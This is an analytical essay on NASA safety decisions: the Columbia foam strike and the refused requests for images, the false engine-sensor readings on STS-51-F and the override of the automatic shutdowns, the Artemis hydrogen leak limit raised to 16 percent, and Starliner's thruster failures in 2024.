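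The Program Requirements Control Board instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. Unlike an anomaly, an action could stay open while the Shuttle flew. The action was first due on 5 December, after the planned 10 November launch of STS-113. The deadline then slipped until after STS-107, Columbia's flight.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113, the tank project argued that the tank was safe because its design and processes had not changed and foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. The Board found that the ramp's design had changed. Even an unchanged design would have been weak evidence of safety, because the ramp would presumably have kept losing foam at the same rate.

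NASA's safety office reported a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. To get this figure, it had counted the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, as equally likely to lose it, and had left out three earlier losses from the left. When the Board reviewed every flight with good enough images, it found losses from the left ramp on 7 of 72. Leaving out STS-107 gives 6 of 71, and the chance of at least one loss on the next two flights would then be:

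1 - (65/71)² ≈ 0.16, or about 1 in 6

NASA had overlooked two of those six losses, but they were visible in images it already had.

The reviewers changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and approved the flight. Because the foam loss was classified only as an action, no rule required anyone to discuss it at the readiness review for STS-107, and it does not appear in the records of that review.

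Managers also had a tight schedule. STS-113 had to bring a crew home from the International Space Station before the crew exceeded a 180-day limit. NASA had promised to launch a station module called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The Board could not show that the schedule determined how managers classified the foam, but thought it might have influenced them.

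### A damage model outside its range

Five camera sites followed the Shuttle during its ascent. On STS-107, two missed the strike, one lost track of Columbia, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. Engineers could therefore see that something large had hit the wing near its front edge, but they couldn't tell exactly where it had hit or what damage it had done. Boeing analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the object was about 20 inches long and struck at about 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. These estimates later proved very accurate.

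To estimate the damage, they used a formula called Crater, which normally served to judge small pieces of ice on launch day:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V - V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage. L, d and ρₚ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. For projectiles of the same shape, the predicted depth grows in proportion to the diameter. Engineers had validated the formula for diameters up to 2 inches, but they entered a diameter of 6 inches for STS-107.

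The difference in volume was much greater. The test projectiles had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches, whereas the Board put the foam at about 1,200, or 400 times as much. Nobody had tested anything close to that size, because engineers did not believe such a piece could hit the orbiter. At the density used in the analysis, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, it would have weighed about 1.7 pounds, and its energy would have been:

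½ × (1.67 / 32.2) × 750² ≈ 14,600 foot-pounds

That is more than two million times the 0.006 foot-pounds in the design requirement. At a shallow angle, most of this energy would not have gone into the wing, but at 20 degrees about 1,700 foot-pounds still would have.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They could not infer from either reason how a much larger piece would behave.

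They treated the carbon panels similarly. A formula based on ice tests from 1984 indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one of their calculated paths had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate at that angle and did no further analysis of the panels. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California.

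Spaceflight Now reprinted an investigation finding that the information available during the flight was enough to determine what the foam had done to the tiles and panels. If so, engineers could have recognised the danger without photographs, provided somebody had already tested large pieces of foam.

### Three requests for photographs

The engineers assigned to analyse the strike formed a Debris Assessment Team, which wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. Managers received three separate requests:

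| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who led the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale asked a military representative on 22 January to start planning |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, head of Shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military support office and said he was only gathering information |
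| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his engineering manager, Paul Shack | Shack replied the next day that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside help |

On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, what he and Hale had started. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA then cancelled the military request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham was also concerned that turning Columbia to show the wing would interrupt its experiments.

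Her question was almost bound to get a "no". If a flight rule had called for images after a large strike, any of those managers could have cited it. Without one, only someone in authority could set a requirement, and the engineers who wanted the images didn't have that authority.

A contractor manager told the team's other leader, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". Most of the team could not explain to the Board what that term meant. The team had to prove that the damage was dangerous before it could get the images needed to find out, much as Thiokol's engineers had been asked to prove that a launch was unsafe.

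Rocha wrote an email saying the decision was "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. On 23 January, Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to try to get the images. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree. Conte took his concern to LeRoy Cain, the flight director for re-entry, who checked with a colleague and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

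There was one more chance to get images on 29 January, when the military offered help. The Mission Management Team had already concluded that the strike was not a safety issue, so William Readdy, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, accepted on condition that taking the images did not interfere with other work, and nobody took any.

### Five meetings in sixteen days

The programme's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day of a flight. During STS-107, it met on 17, 21, 24, 27 and 31 January. It did not meet over the holiday weekend, when Boeing's analysts were studying the foam strike and the engineers were deciding they needed images.

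At the meeting on 21 January, Ham dismissed the foam as a concern for Columbia, saying "there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in the rationale NASA had accepted for flying after STS-112. After reading it, she emailed the Shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, that it "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the review that accepted it. If the rationale no longer held, NASA would have to delay the next flight, STS-114, which Ham was also helping to manage.

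An hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin and another manager, Ralph Roe, whether NASA could say that foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" that afternoon and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Despite this warning, the managers did not renew the request for images.

On 24 January, the Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. The team found no threat to the flight but stressed its uncertainty about where the foam had hit and about the use of Crater. An hour later, McCormack summarised the analysis for the Mission Management Team without the team's charts. He mentioned the uncertainty and the possibility of losing a whole tile. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed that it would.

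Some participants on the telephone could not hear part of the discussion, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. A flight director had already told the crew by email that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them.

Daily meetings would have given the engineers more chances to raise their concerns, but probably would not have been enough. The managers already believed that foam could not seriously damage the wing, and the Board found that they sought only the opinion of a tile specialist who agreed with them and was not an expert on the carbon panels.

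### What NASA had not decided beforehand

The Board described the strike as "well outside the activities covered by normal mission flight rules". But NASA had procedures for analysing events outside its experience, and these called for the engineers to become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and direction from the Shuttle programme. Nobody gave them that status, so they had a deadline but no manager responsible for their work.

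The procedures also did not say how large a strike, or how much uncertainty about it, required an inspection. An Apollo-style rule could have required images if debris above a certain size hit the heat shield and engineers could not rule out serious damage. Ham would then have had to justify refusing an inspection, rather than the engineers having to justify requesting one.

An inspection rule would have been hard to justify without a way to respond to any damage found. NASA had prepared neither a heat shield repair nor a rescue flight, so Ham's remark that little could be done was accurate about its preparations. But she drew the wrong conclusion, because nobody had yet tried to find out what was possible. Columbia's managers had nothing comparable to the draft lifeboat procedures that Apollo 13's controllers started from.

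A few engineers did contingency planning on their own. Carlisle Campbell in Houston and Robert Daugherty at NASA's Langley centre worried that heat could enter the wheel well and burst the tyres. Daugherty arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, because astronauts were using the simulator during the day. He found that the crew could survive such a landing, though it would be very serious. The engineers' concerns never reached the Mission Management Team.

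### Could NASA have saved the crew?

After the accident, the Board asked NASA to work out whether it could have repaired Columbia or rescued the crew if it had discovered the damage early. NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) assumed that military images would be inconclusive and built this timeline:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Managers learn of the strike |
| 18 January | NASA requests military images |
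| 19 January | Controllers write a procedure for an inspection spacewalk |
| 20 January | An astronaut sees the damage; the crew shut down equipment and begin saving supplies |
| 21 January to 10 February | Engineers prepare a repair and a rescue in parallel |
| 10, 11 or 12 February | Atlantis launches |
| 15 February | Columbia runs out of lithium hydroxide, which removes carbon dioxide from the air |

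Columbia carried no robot arm, so one astronaut would have stretched from the payload bay door to the wing while another climbed along him to look at the wing's front edge. NASA rated this inspection low risk.

Atlantis was already due to launch on 1 March. Its main engines were installed, and its boosters were attached to a tank. NASA thought that if crews worked around the clock, it could launch Atlantis by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis to Columbia, and Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits.

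The repair was much less promising. To repair a six-inch hole in a carbon panel, astronauts would have pushed a bag of scrap metal into the wing, then bags of water that would freeze in place, and covered the hole with insulation. The aim was to keep the wing intact just long enough for the crew to bail out at 34,000 feet. NASA's thermal analysis was inconclusive, and the agency considered success unlikely.

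The rescue depended on the generous assumptions that Atlantis would have no problems during an accelerated preparation, that the damage would be clearly visible, and that NASA would be willing to launch a second crew with the same kind of foam on the tank. The last assumption would have been the hardest to accept, because at least two of the three most recent flights had lost foam from the bipod ramp, and the other had launched at night without usable images of the ramp.

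Spaceflight Now reported that the repair and rescue had virtually no chance of happening, because managers had no conclusive proof of a breach by the third or fourth day and might not have risked another orbiter. The risk to another orbiter is a strong objection, but the objection about proof is partly circular, since managers lacked proof because they had not looked. The Board concluded that a rescue was conceivable if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic. NASA cancelled the request for images on that seventh day, 22 January.

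### Inspections and a rescue Shuttle

The Board recommended inspecting the heat shield early in every mission and making it a standard requirement to take images of every Shuttle in orbit. It also called for the means to repair damage in orbit, and for simulations in which the Mission Management Team would have to deal with uncertain threats to the crew.

When the Shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, NASA had made inspection part of the flight plan. Astronauts scanned the wing edges and nose with sensors on a boom attached to the robot arm. Before docking with the space station, the commander flipped the orbiter so the station's crew could photograph its underside. Engineers compared the images with damage limits based on tests and analysis. On that first flight, they found two strips of filler sticking out between tiles, which might have increased heating during re-entry. An astronaut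 pulled them out by hand on a spacewalk.

The inspection on STS-118, in August 2007, is a closer comparison with Columbia. It found a gouge about three and a half inches long on Endeavour's underside that went through the tile to the felt layer beneath. The crew measured it with the boom's sensors, and engineers on the ground tested copies of the damage under re-entry heating. Managers decided against a repair, and Endeavour landed safely. In 2003, managers had also decided that tile damage could be repaired after landing, but they had never seen the damage.

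NASA also planned a rescue for each flight, though it never had to launch one. A crew at the space station could shelter there until another Shuttle arrived. The crew that serviced the Hubble Space Telescope in May 2009 could not reach the station, so NASA kept Endeavour ready on a second launch pad. No other Shuttle was available for the last flight, in July 2011, so NASA sent only four astronauts, who could return on Russian Soyuz capsules if necessary.

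## STS-51-F and Artemis: bad sensors and limits that were changed

In July 1985, flight controllers received some false engine temperature readings on STS-51-F, a flight of the Shuttle Challenger. An engine computer shut down a healthy engine because of one false reading. A second engine might also have shut down if a controller had not asked the crew to switch off the limits that triggered automatic shutdowns.

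A redline protects a vehicle only if the instrument works and the limit comes from tests that resemble real conditions. The instruments failed on STS-51-F. On NASA's Artemis flights to the Moon, launch teams faced a doubtful sensor and a limit on leaking hydrogen that NASA later quadrupled.

### Two shutdowns in 17 days

Shuttle computers started the three main engines a few seconds before liftoff to check them while the vehicle was still on the pad. On 12 July 1985, a coolant valve on engine 2 was slow to move from fully open to the 70 percent position needed for the start. The computers shut down all three engines, and the crew climbed out. The shutdown only delayed the launch, so nobody had a reason to override it.

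Challenger lifted off on 29 July. Each main engine had a high-pressure hydrogen fuel pump driven by a hot-gas turbine, and the engine could explode if the pump overheated. Two sensors on each engine measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine. They were very thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with temperature, and they worked in heat that could come close to melting them.

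The engine computer sampled each sensor once a second and needed three successive samples above the redline to shut the engine down. It treated extremely high readings as signs of a broken sensor and ignored them. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the cutoff, called the "reasonableness limit", as 2,900 degrees Rankine, about 2,440°F. This check worked well when a sensor wire snapped, but if the wire failed slowly, the reading could drift into the range between the redline and the cutoff, where it looked like the reading from an overheating pump.

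That happened on engine 1. Its first sensor began to drift two minutes into the flight. The second failed about a minute and a half later, and the computer detected the bad reading and stopped using that sensor. That left only the drifting sensor, and when its reading crossed the redline, the computer shut the engine down.

| Time after liftoff | Event | Automatic shutdown limits on the other two engines |
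|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Engine 1's first sensor begins to drift | On |
| About 3:40 | Engine 1's second sensor fails | On |
| 5:43 | The first sensor crosses the redline, and engine 1 shuts down | Switched off by the software |
| 7:00 | Challenger can now reach a runway in Europe on one engine | Switched on again by the crew |
| 8:13 | One of engine 3's sensors crosses the redline | Switched off by the crew soon afterwards |
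| 9:42 | The two remaining engines cut off as planned | |

After engine 1 stopped, the flight dynamics officer, Brian Perry, chose *abort to orbit* from the Shuttle's abort options, which meant the crew would carry on to a lower orbit than planned. To lighten the vehicle, Challenger burned off about two tons of propellant meant for manoeuvres in orbit. This burn began only 25 seconds after the shutdown, according to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the Houston staff newsletter.

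Challenger ended its climb 110 feet per second short of its target speed of nearly 26,000. The crew later raised the orbit with the manoeuvring engines, and the mission went well enough for managers to extend it by a day.

### Why the override was sound

Jenny Howard was the booster systems officer, the controller who watched the main engines. At 8 minutes and 13 seconds, she saw one of engine 3's two sensors go bad. Three of the six sensors had now failed, and the other sensor on engine 3 was reading close to the redline. She called "limits to inhibit", telling the crew to stop the computers from shutting down an engine if a reading crossed the redline.

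Howard could recommend this but not order it. Cleon Lacefield, the flight director, accepted her recommendation, and the astronaut Dick Richards radioed it to Gordon Fullerton, Challenger's commander. The engine limits had a cockpit switch, so engineers had foreseen that a crew might need to turn them off. Howard described working out where that switch should be as one of her most important jobs. The software had also turned off the limits on the other engines two and a half minutes earlier, after engine 1 stopped.

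Howard also had evidence besides the temperature readings. If the pump had been running hot, the engine's oxidizer valve should have moved to give the pump more power, and the discharge pressures should have changed. Engineers confirmed after the flight that neither had happened on engine 1. Howard said engine 3's other measurements looked good too. Sensors of this type had a history of failing, and the pattern on engine 3 resembled what she had just seen on engine 1.

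The phase of flight mattered as much as the readings. Shortly before engine 3's sensor failed, Challenger had passed the last point at which it could lose another engine and still drop its external tank safely and land in Europe. It now needed two engines to reach orbit. Howard could take this into account, while the engine computer only compared temperatures with a limit.

Earlier, at seven minutes, when Challenger could survive another shutdown, she had asked for the limits to go back on. That is good evidence that she was not just silencing an inconvenient alarm. "We don't want to inhibit (the sensors) unless we really have to," she said afterwards.

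Rehearsal also helped. Three days before launch, the same team had practised an abort to orbit after losing the centre engine, the one that later failed in flight. Perry said the real event had seemed familiar. NASA's account mentions no false temperature readings in that simulation, so the practice probably prepared the team better for the abort than for deciding whether to trust a sensor.

The override was still risky because, if engine 3 had really overheated with the limits off, a person would have had to notice and react about as fast as a computer. NASA's newsletter called the decision a gamble, "perhaps not against great odds".

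Howard's decision may also have made no difference. Tom Holloway, who headed the Flight Director Office, warned against saying that she had saved the Shuttle, because nobody could be sure the sensor would have shut down engine 3. The mission report found that the engine's other sensor had stayed within limits. Perry added that the crew always had an acceptable place to land, and that the problem was where the tank would come down. None of this makes the decision worse, because Howard had to make it without knowing how the last sensor would behave.

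NASA's conduct before the flight is harder to defend, because it had kept flying sensors that were known to have failed before. STS-51-F was also the first of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint. But NASA did not change the redline to deal with the faulty sensors. It planned to use a new sensor from the next flight, on 24 August, and said it would not launch again until it fully understood the shutdown.

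### How many sensors should have to agree

Adding sensors does not automatically make a system safer, because the designer must also decide how many of them have to trip before the engine shuts down. Suppose that each sensor has a 1 percent chance per flight of falsely reading above the redline, and a 1 percent chance of missing a pump that really is overheating. These rates are only for illustration, and the calculation assumes that sensors fail independently of each other. The chance of a false shutdown is then:

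- if one of two sensors must trip: 1 - 0.99² = 0.0199
- if two of two must trip: 0.01² = 0.0001
- if two of three must trip: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Missed failures, by contrast, are more likely when both sensors must trip, because a single bad sensor can then prevent the shutdown. If one trip is enough, an overheating engine keeps running only when both sensors miss the problem.

| Sensors that must trip | False shutdowns in 10,000 flights | Missed failures in 10,000 real overheatings |
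|---|---|---|
| One of two | 199 | 1 |
| Two of two | 1 | 199 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

The two columns carry different weight because real overheating is rare. If a pump overheats on one flight in 1,000, then 10,000 flights include only ten real cases. Requiring both sensors would miss about 0.2 of those ten, while requiring only one would miss almost none. A designer who requires both therefore avoids 198 false shutdowns at the price of about 0.2 missed failures:

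198 / 0.198 = 1,000

At these rates, letting a single sensor shut down the engine makes sense only if a missed failure is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false shutdown. That could easily be true on the pad, where a false shutdown delays the launch by a few weeks and an exploding engine could kill the crew. During ascent, a false shutdown can itself endanger the crew, so the ratio is much smaller. Requiring two of three sensors to agree does well at avoiding both missed failures and false shutdowns, but it needs a third sensor on every engine.

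The voting rule can also change during a flight. While both sensors on an engine worked, the computer presumably needed both to agree before shutting the engine down. After the computer rejected one sensor on engine 1, the remaining sensor could trigger a shutdown alone. In the example, this would raise the chance of a false shutdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Challenger's six sensors had the same design and worked in similar heat, and three of them failed within about six minutes. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing at least three would be roughly:

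20 × 0.01³ = 0.00002, or about 1 in 50,000

A shared weakness is a much better explanation. If sensors share a weakness, adding another of the same design helps less than the table suggests. The valve position and pressure readings were more useful to Howard than another platinum wire would have been, because whatever was destroying the wires was unlikely to affect those readings in the same way.

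### The Artemis I scrubs

Artemis I was the uncrewed first flight of the Space Launch System (SLS), a Moon rocket with main engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's. Hydrogen leaks delayed both Artemis I and Artemis II. In November 2026, NASA was still working on the fitting responsible for the leaks and testing a two-seal version for Artemis III, according to Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026).

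A temperature reading caused the first scrub, on 29 August 2022. A small flow of liquid hydrogen has to chill the engines before they start, and a sensor indicated that one of the four was still too warm. The team could not determine within the two-hour launch window whether the engine or the sensor was at fault. Engineers later concluded that the sensor was probably wrong and the engine had been cold enough.

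The scrub was still right. Like Howard, the team had one doubtful reading and other data that contradicted it, but the team was on the ground and could spend days comparing them. Launching could have damaged an engine if the reading was correct.

Aviation Week's *Launch Team Assessing Possible Hydrogen Leak* reported that signs of a hydrogen leak had already appeared that morning, when the team switched from filling the tank slowly to filling it fast. The leak was at the *tail service mast umbilical*, the connection at the base of the rocket through which the ground equipment supplies hydrogen. It includes an eight-inch line for filling and draining the tank and a four-inch line for bleeding hydrogen off. Both have fittings that must seal tightly at -423°F and then separate at liftoff.

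The two fittings share a cavity, which the ground equipment flushes with helium. A tube draws gas from the cavity to a mass spectrometer, which identifies gases by the mass of their molecules. In 2022, the limit was 4 percent hydrogen. During a rehearsal that summer, an operator opened a vent valve on the hydrogen tank in time to stop the reading at 3.9 percent. Weber, a senior launch engineer quoted in NASASpaceflight's *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives* (2022), said the operator had done exactly what her instructions called for.

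At the second launch attempt, on 3 September, the leak exceeded the limit and NASA scrubbed again. Technicians replaced seals while the rocket stood on the pad, and engineers wrote a new procedure for loading propellant. On 21 September, NASA filled the tanks as a test. The connection again leaked above the limit, so controllers stopped the flow and let the connection warm up to allow the seal to settle back into place. When they resumed, the concentration stayed well below 4 percent, according to SpaceNews' *SLS tanking test*. Artemis I launched that November.

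### From 4 percent to 16 percent

NASA raised the hydrogen limit between Artemis I and Artemis II. Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, the launch director for both, told reporters in February 2026 that the new limit was 16 percent, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026).

According to Aerospace America, she cited as evidence at the same briefing a test in which an outside agency had added hydrogen to find out when it would catch fire. She said it did not catch fire at 16 percent.

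Hydrogen burns in ordinary air at concentrations from about 4 percent to 75 percent, so a mixture with 16 percent hydrogen would ignite easily. The test result still makes sense if the test reproduced the helium-filled cavity, where there is too little oxygen for a fire. In that case, the old limit was very cautious, because it treated the gas in the cavity as if it were mixed with air.

If this explanation is right, the new limit is safe only while the helium keeps the air out. A team relying on the limit also needs to know that the helium is flowing and, ideally, how much oxygen is in the cavity. A mass spectrometer can measure the oxygen. Shoemaker and Crimi, who worked on the Shuttle's gas detection system, wrote that it monitored other gases besides hydrogen, including oxygen, helium and argon.

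Gas can also escape from the cavity. John Honeycutt, who chaired the Artemis II Mission Management Team, said that if leaking hydrogen mixed with the outside air and ignited, the result could be a small flame that went out or "something much worse than that". A larger leak inside the cavity presumably lets more hydrogen escape, and the ignition test, as Blackwell-Thompson described it, would not cover the escaped hydrogen.

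Her short account also omits the lowest concentration at which the hydrogen ignited, so the margin is unclear. That concentration could have been 17 percent or 40. The account also omits how closely the test matched the temperature, pressure and shape of the real cavity.

An unrealistic test of this hardware has misled NASA before. In 1990, hydrogen leaks grounded the Shuttle fleet for months, a period ground crews called "the summer of hydrogen". Weber later wrote that the supplier had been testing its seals with liquid nitrogen. Nitrogen molecules are larger than hydrogen molecules, and liquid nitrogen is warmer than liquid hydrogen, so a seal could pass the test and still leak hydrogen on the pad.

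### The rehearsals for Artemis II

Before Artemis II, NASA ran a *wet dress rehearsal*, a practice countdown with real propellant. Freezing weather and wind delayed it by two days. On 2 February 2026, the leak at the umbilical stayed within limits while the team filled the tank slowly. *Artemis II* (Bergin, 2026) reports that the concentration of leaked propellant rose from 12 percent to 16 when they switched to fast filling. Controllers stopped loading twice because of the leak. They warmed the fitting as they had in 2022, tried again, and eventually filled every tank.

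A reading of 12 percent was three times the old limit, so the team would have had to stop earlier under the 2022 rules. The new limit gave them more room, and they stayed within it. In the last ten minutes of the countdown, the leak grew very quickly when they began to pressurise the tank. The count stopped with 5 minutes and 15 seconds left, and NASA gave up its February launch dates.

NASA (2026) wrote that the ground launch sequencer, the program that runs the end of the countdown, stopped the count automatically, but Blackwell-Thompson said that an operator "immediately gave a cut off". Nobody tried to continue the count above 16 percent.

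Honeycutt admitted that the leak "caught us off guard". NASA had redesigned a valve and a hose after Artemis I, and Blackwell-Thompson said that neither leaked this time. NASA had also tested the fittings, but no test stand reproduces a fully assembled rocket 98 metres tall, and Honeycutt said in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* that engineers were "pretty limited" in how realistic they could make those tests.

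Technicians replaced two seals. A partial fuelling on 12 February was meant to check the repair, but a clogged filter in the ground equipment apparently reduced the flow of hydrogen. The lower flow weakened the test, because the leak in the first rehearsal had begun to increase when the team switched to fast filling. The team still collected data at the point where the leak had appeared before, and replaced the filter.

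NASA then held a second full rehearsal, which ended on 19 February. Operators practised the last ten minutes of the countdown twice, with a pause and a reset in between to imitate a launch attempt that runs into trouble. They ended the second run with 29 seconds left, and Fortune (2026) reported no significant leakage.

The next day, NASA said it could launch as early as 6 March. A day later, engineers found that helium was not flowing properly to the rocket's upper stage, so NASA took the rocket back to its assembly building and missed the March dates too. A seal in another quick-disconnect fitting had restricted the flow. According to Astronomy's *Artemis 2 on track for April 1 launch*, engineers redesigned the fitting without that seal.

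At the Flight Readiness Review on 12 March, every team voted "go". NASA decided against a third fuelling test, although workers had taken the rocket off the pad and opened it up after the second test. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA manager, explained in *NASA says its Artemis 2 moon rocket is all fixed up* that each fuelling used up some of the tanks' life, and that she wanted the next one to be on a day when NASA could launch. The decision was reasonable because the launch countdown would repeat the same fuelling under the same limits, and the team could still scrub the launch.

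### Launch day

On 1 April, the team had filled the tanks by early afternoon. Two problems came up later, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Today Still Looking Good for Artemis II*. Controllers first had to fix a communications fault in the flight termination system, which lets the range destroy a rocket that goes off course.

Then, 39 minutes before the launch window opened, engineers were investigating an out-of-range temperature reading. It came from one of two batteries in the launch abort system, which pulls the crew capsule away from a failing rocket. The countdown continued while they checked whether the battery or its sensor was at fault. Within about 20 minutes, they decided it was the sensor.

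The engineers made the same judgement as Howard, but with more time and a safer alternative, since they could have held the clock or scrubbed if they had been unable to decide. SpacePolicyOnline gives their conclusion but not their evidence, so an outsider cannot tell whether they had an independent measurement or just found the reading implausible. The difference matters because a crew needs the abort system when something else has gone wrong.

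The team extended the planned hold at ten minutes to finish its work. After a final "go" poll, Artemis II lifted off at 6:35 p.m., 11 minutes into a two-hour window. The crew flew around the Moon and returned to Earth.

Victor Glover, the pilot of Artemis II, later recalled a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that receiving the warning five minutes later could have changed everything. The service module's propulsion system also had a leak, which the commander, Reid Wiseman, said could have been a very serious problem, according to Perfil's *El comandante Reid Weisman reveló que Artemis II afrontó "un problema muy serio"* (2026).

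### Revising a limit and relaxing it

NASA's change to the hydrogen limit superficially resembles its acceptance of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident. In both cases, a recurring problem threatened the schedule, and NASA ended up accepting more of it than before. The important difference is what managers relied on when they accepted it.

The ignition test measured the hazard directly, by adding hydrogen to see at what concentration it would burn. If it had burned at 5 percent, NASA would have had no grounds for a higher limit. A laboratory can repeat such a test many times and go well above the proposed limit without endangering anyone.

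A run of safe flights is much weaker evidence. On the night before the Challenger accident, Mulloy pointed to 24 successful launches under the existing criteria. If every one of those launches had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been:

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08, or about 1 in 12

So a clean record of that length cannot rule out a risk nobody would knowingly accept. It is even weaker evidence of safety if conditions change, as they did when the temperature fell far below anything in the record.

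Having a test is not enough, though. Marshall's test of cut O-rings showed that a damaged ring could hold pressure, but not why hot gas was reaching the rings or how much worse the damage could get. Mulloy kept clearing flights even after the erosion went beyond the calculated maximum. The Artemis team, by contrast, stopped when the hydrogen reached 16 percent in February 2026, replaced the seals and lost its launch dates.

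Timing also matters, mainly for changes that loosen a limit. NASA set the 16 percent limit after one flight and before the countdown for the next, when nobody knew what the next leak would measure. If managers had instead raised the limit on 2 February, with the reading at 15 percent, they would have known exactly which number would let them continue. Tightening a limit at the last minute is less dangerous because the worst result is usually an unnecessary delay, so Mulloy's complaint about a new criterion on the eve of launch would have been much stronger if Thiokol had been asking to fly in colder weather than before.

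Howard's override on STS-51-F applied only to that flight, for a minute and a half at most, and did not revise or relax the redline for the next crew.

The change to the hydrogen limit passes most of these tests, but outsiders cannot verify that it passes the central one. NASA had an obvious interest in a higher limit after the scrubs of 2022, and it has publicly justified the change only in a few sentences at a press conference. Other engineers could check whether 16 percent leaves a real margin if NASA published a test report giving the lowest concentration that ignited and the amount of oxygen present.

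## Starliner in 2024: deciding how the crew would come home

In June 2024, the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. Five of its thrusters failed on the way. For the next eleven weeks, NASA and Boeing debated whether the two should come home in it. Unlike Columbia's managers, they all knew about the fault from the start and had another spacecraft that could collect the crew.

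On 24 August 2024, every NASA organisation in the final poll chose to send Starliner back without its crew, and it landed safely two weeks later. In February 2026, NASA still classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap, and its investigators criticised how managers had run the debate.

### Risks accepted before launch

NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other was grounded. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner flew uncrewed tests in 2019 and 2022, and the 2024 flight was its first with a crew.

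Starliner uses pressurised helium to feed propellant to its thrusters. In May 2024, with the capsule already on its rocket, engineers found a helium leak. Replacing the seal would have meant taking the capsule off the rocket. Managers decided to fly with the leak because it was small and steady, and the capsule had helium to spare.

That reasoning established how much helium Starliner could safely lose, but not what was wrong with the seal. SpaceQ (2026) reports that seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module, the section behind the crew capsule, leaked during the flight. NASA's investigators thought the most probable causes were seal material degraded by the oxidizer and poorly fitting O-rings. Faults like these can affect every seal of the same design, so the leak on the pad was probably a sign that the other seals could leak too.

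The thrusters were a bigger risk, and NASA had more warning about them. Some had failed on each of the two uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of those flights had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of the agency's investigation report. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause. The capsule had landed both times, which probably made the failures easier to accept, as with the foam on the Shuttle.

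### A flight rule waived near the station

Starliner's service module had 28 small thrusters for steering and holding position. As Starliner approached the station on 6 June, its computers shut down five thrusters at the rear because their thrust had dropped. Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station, and it had less control over where its nose pointed. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked.

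The failures forced NASA to decide whether to waive a flight rule, as Buntz (2025) reported from the astronauts' accounts. Rules for approaching the station protect both the station's crew and the visiting crew. They require a spacecraft to keep enough working thrusters in reserve that one more failure will not leave it drifting beside the station. A spacecraft that has lost this reserve normally backs away.

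Backing away would have depended on the same set of thrusters, so the spacecraft might not have been able to retreat safely. NASA's investigators later endorsed the decision to dock, judging that backing off for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. Isaacman agreed that controllers had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. They could not wait on the ground, as a launch team can. This was a better waiver than Mulloy's for the O-rings, because the controllers had compared the danger of breaking the rule with the danger of obeying it.

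Once Starliner had docked, the crew was no longer in immediate danger and could stay on the station while engineers investigated. NASA dropped a plan for a 26 June return.

### Two readings of the same tests

Engineers at NASA's White Sands test site in New Mexico fired a new thruster, meant for a later Starliner, in the patterns of a real flight. They ran the pattern for the trip to the station twice and the one for the trip home five times. The thruster lost thrust much as the ones in orbit had. When they took it apart, they found that a Teflon seal in the oxidizer valve had swollen and was partly blocking the flow.

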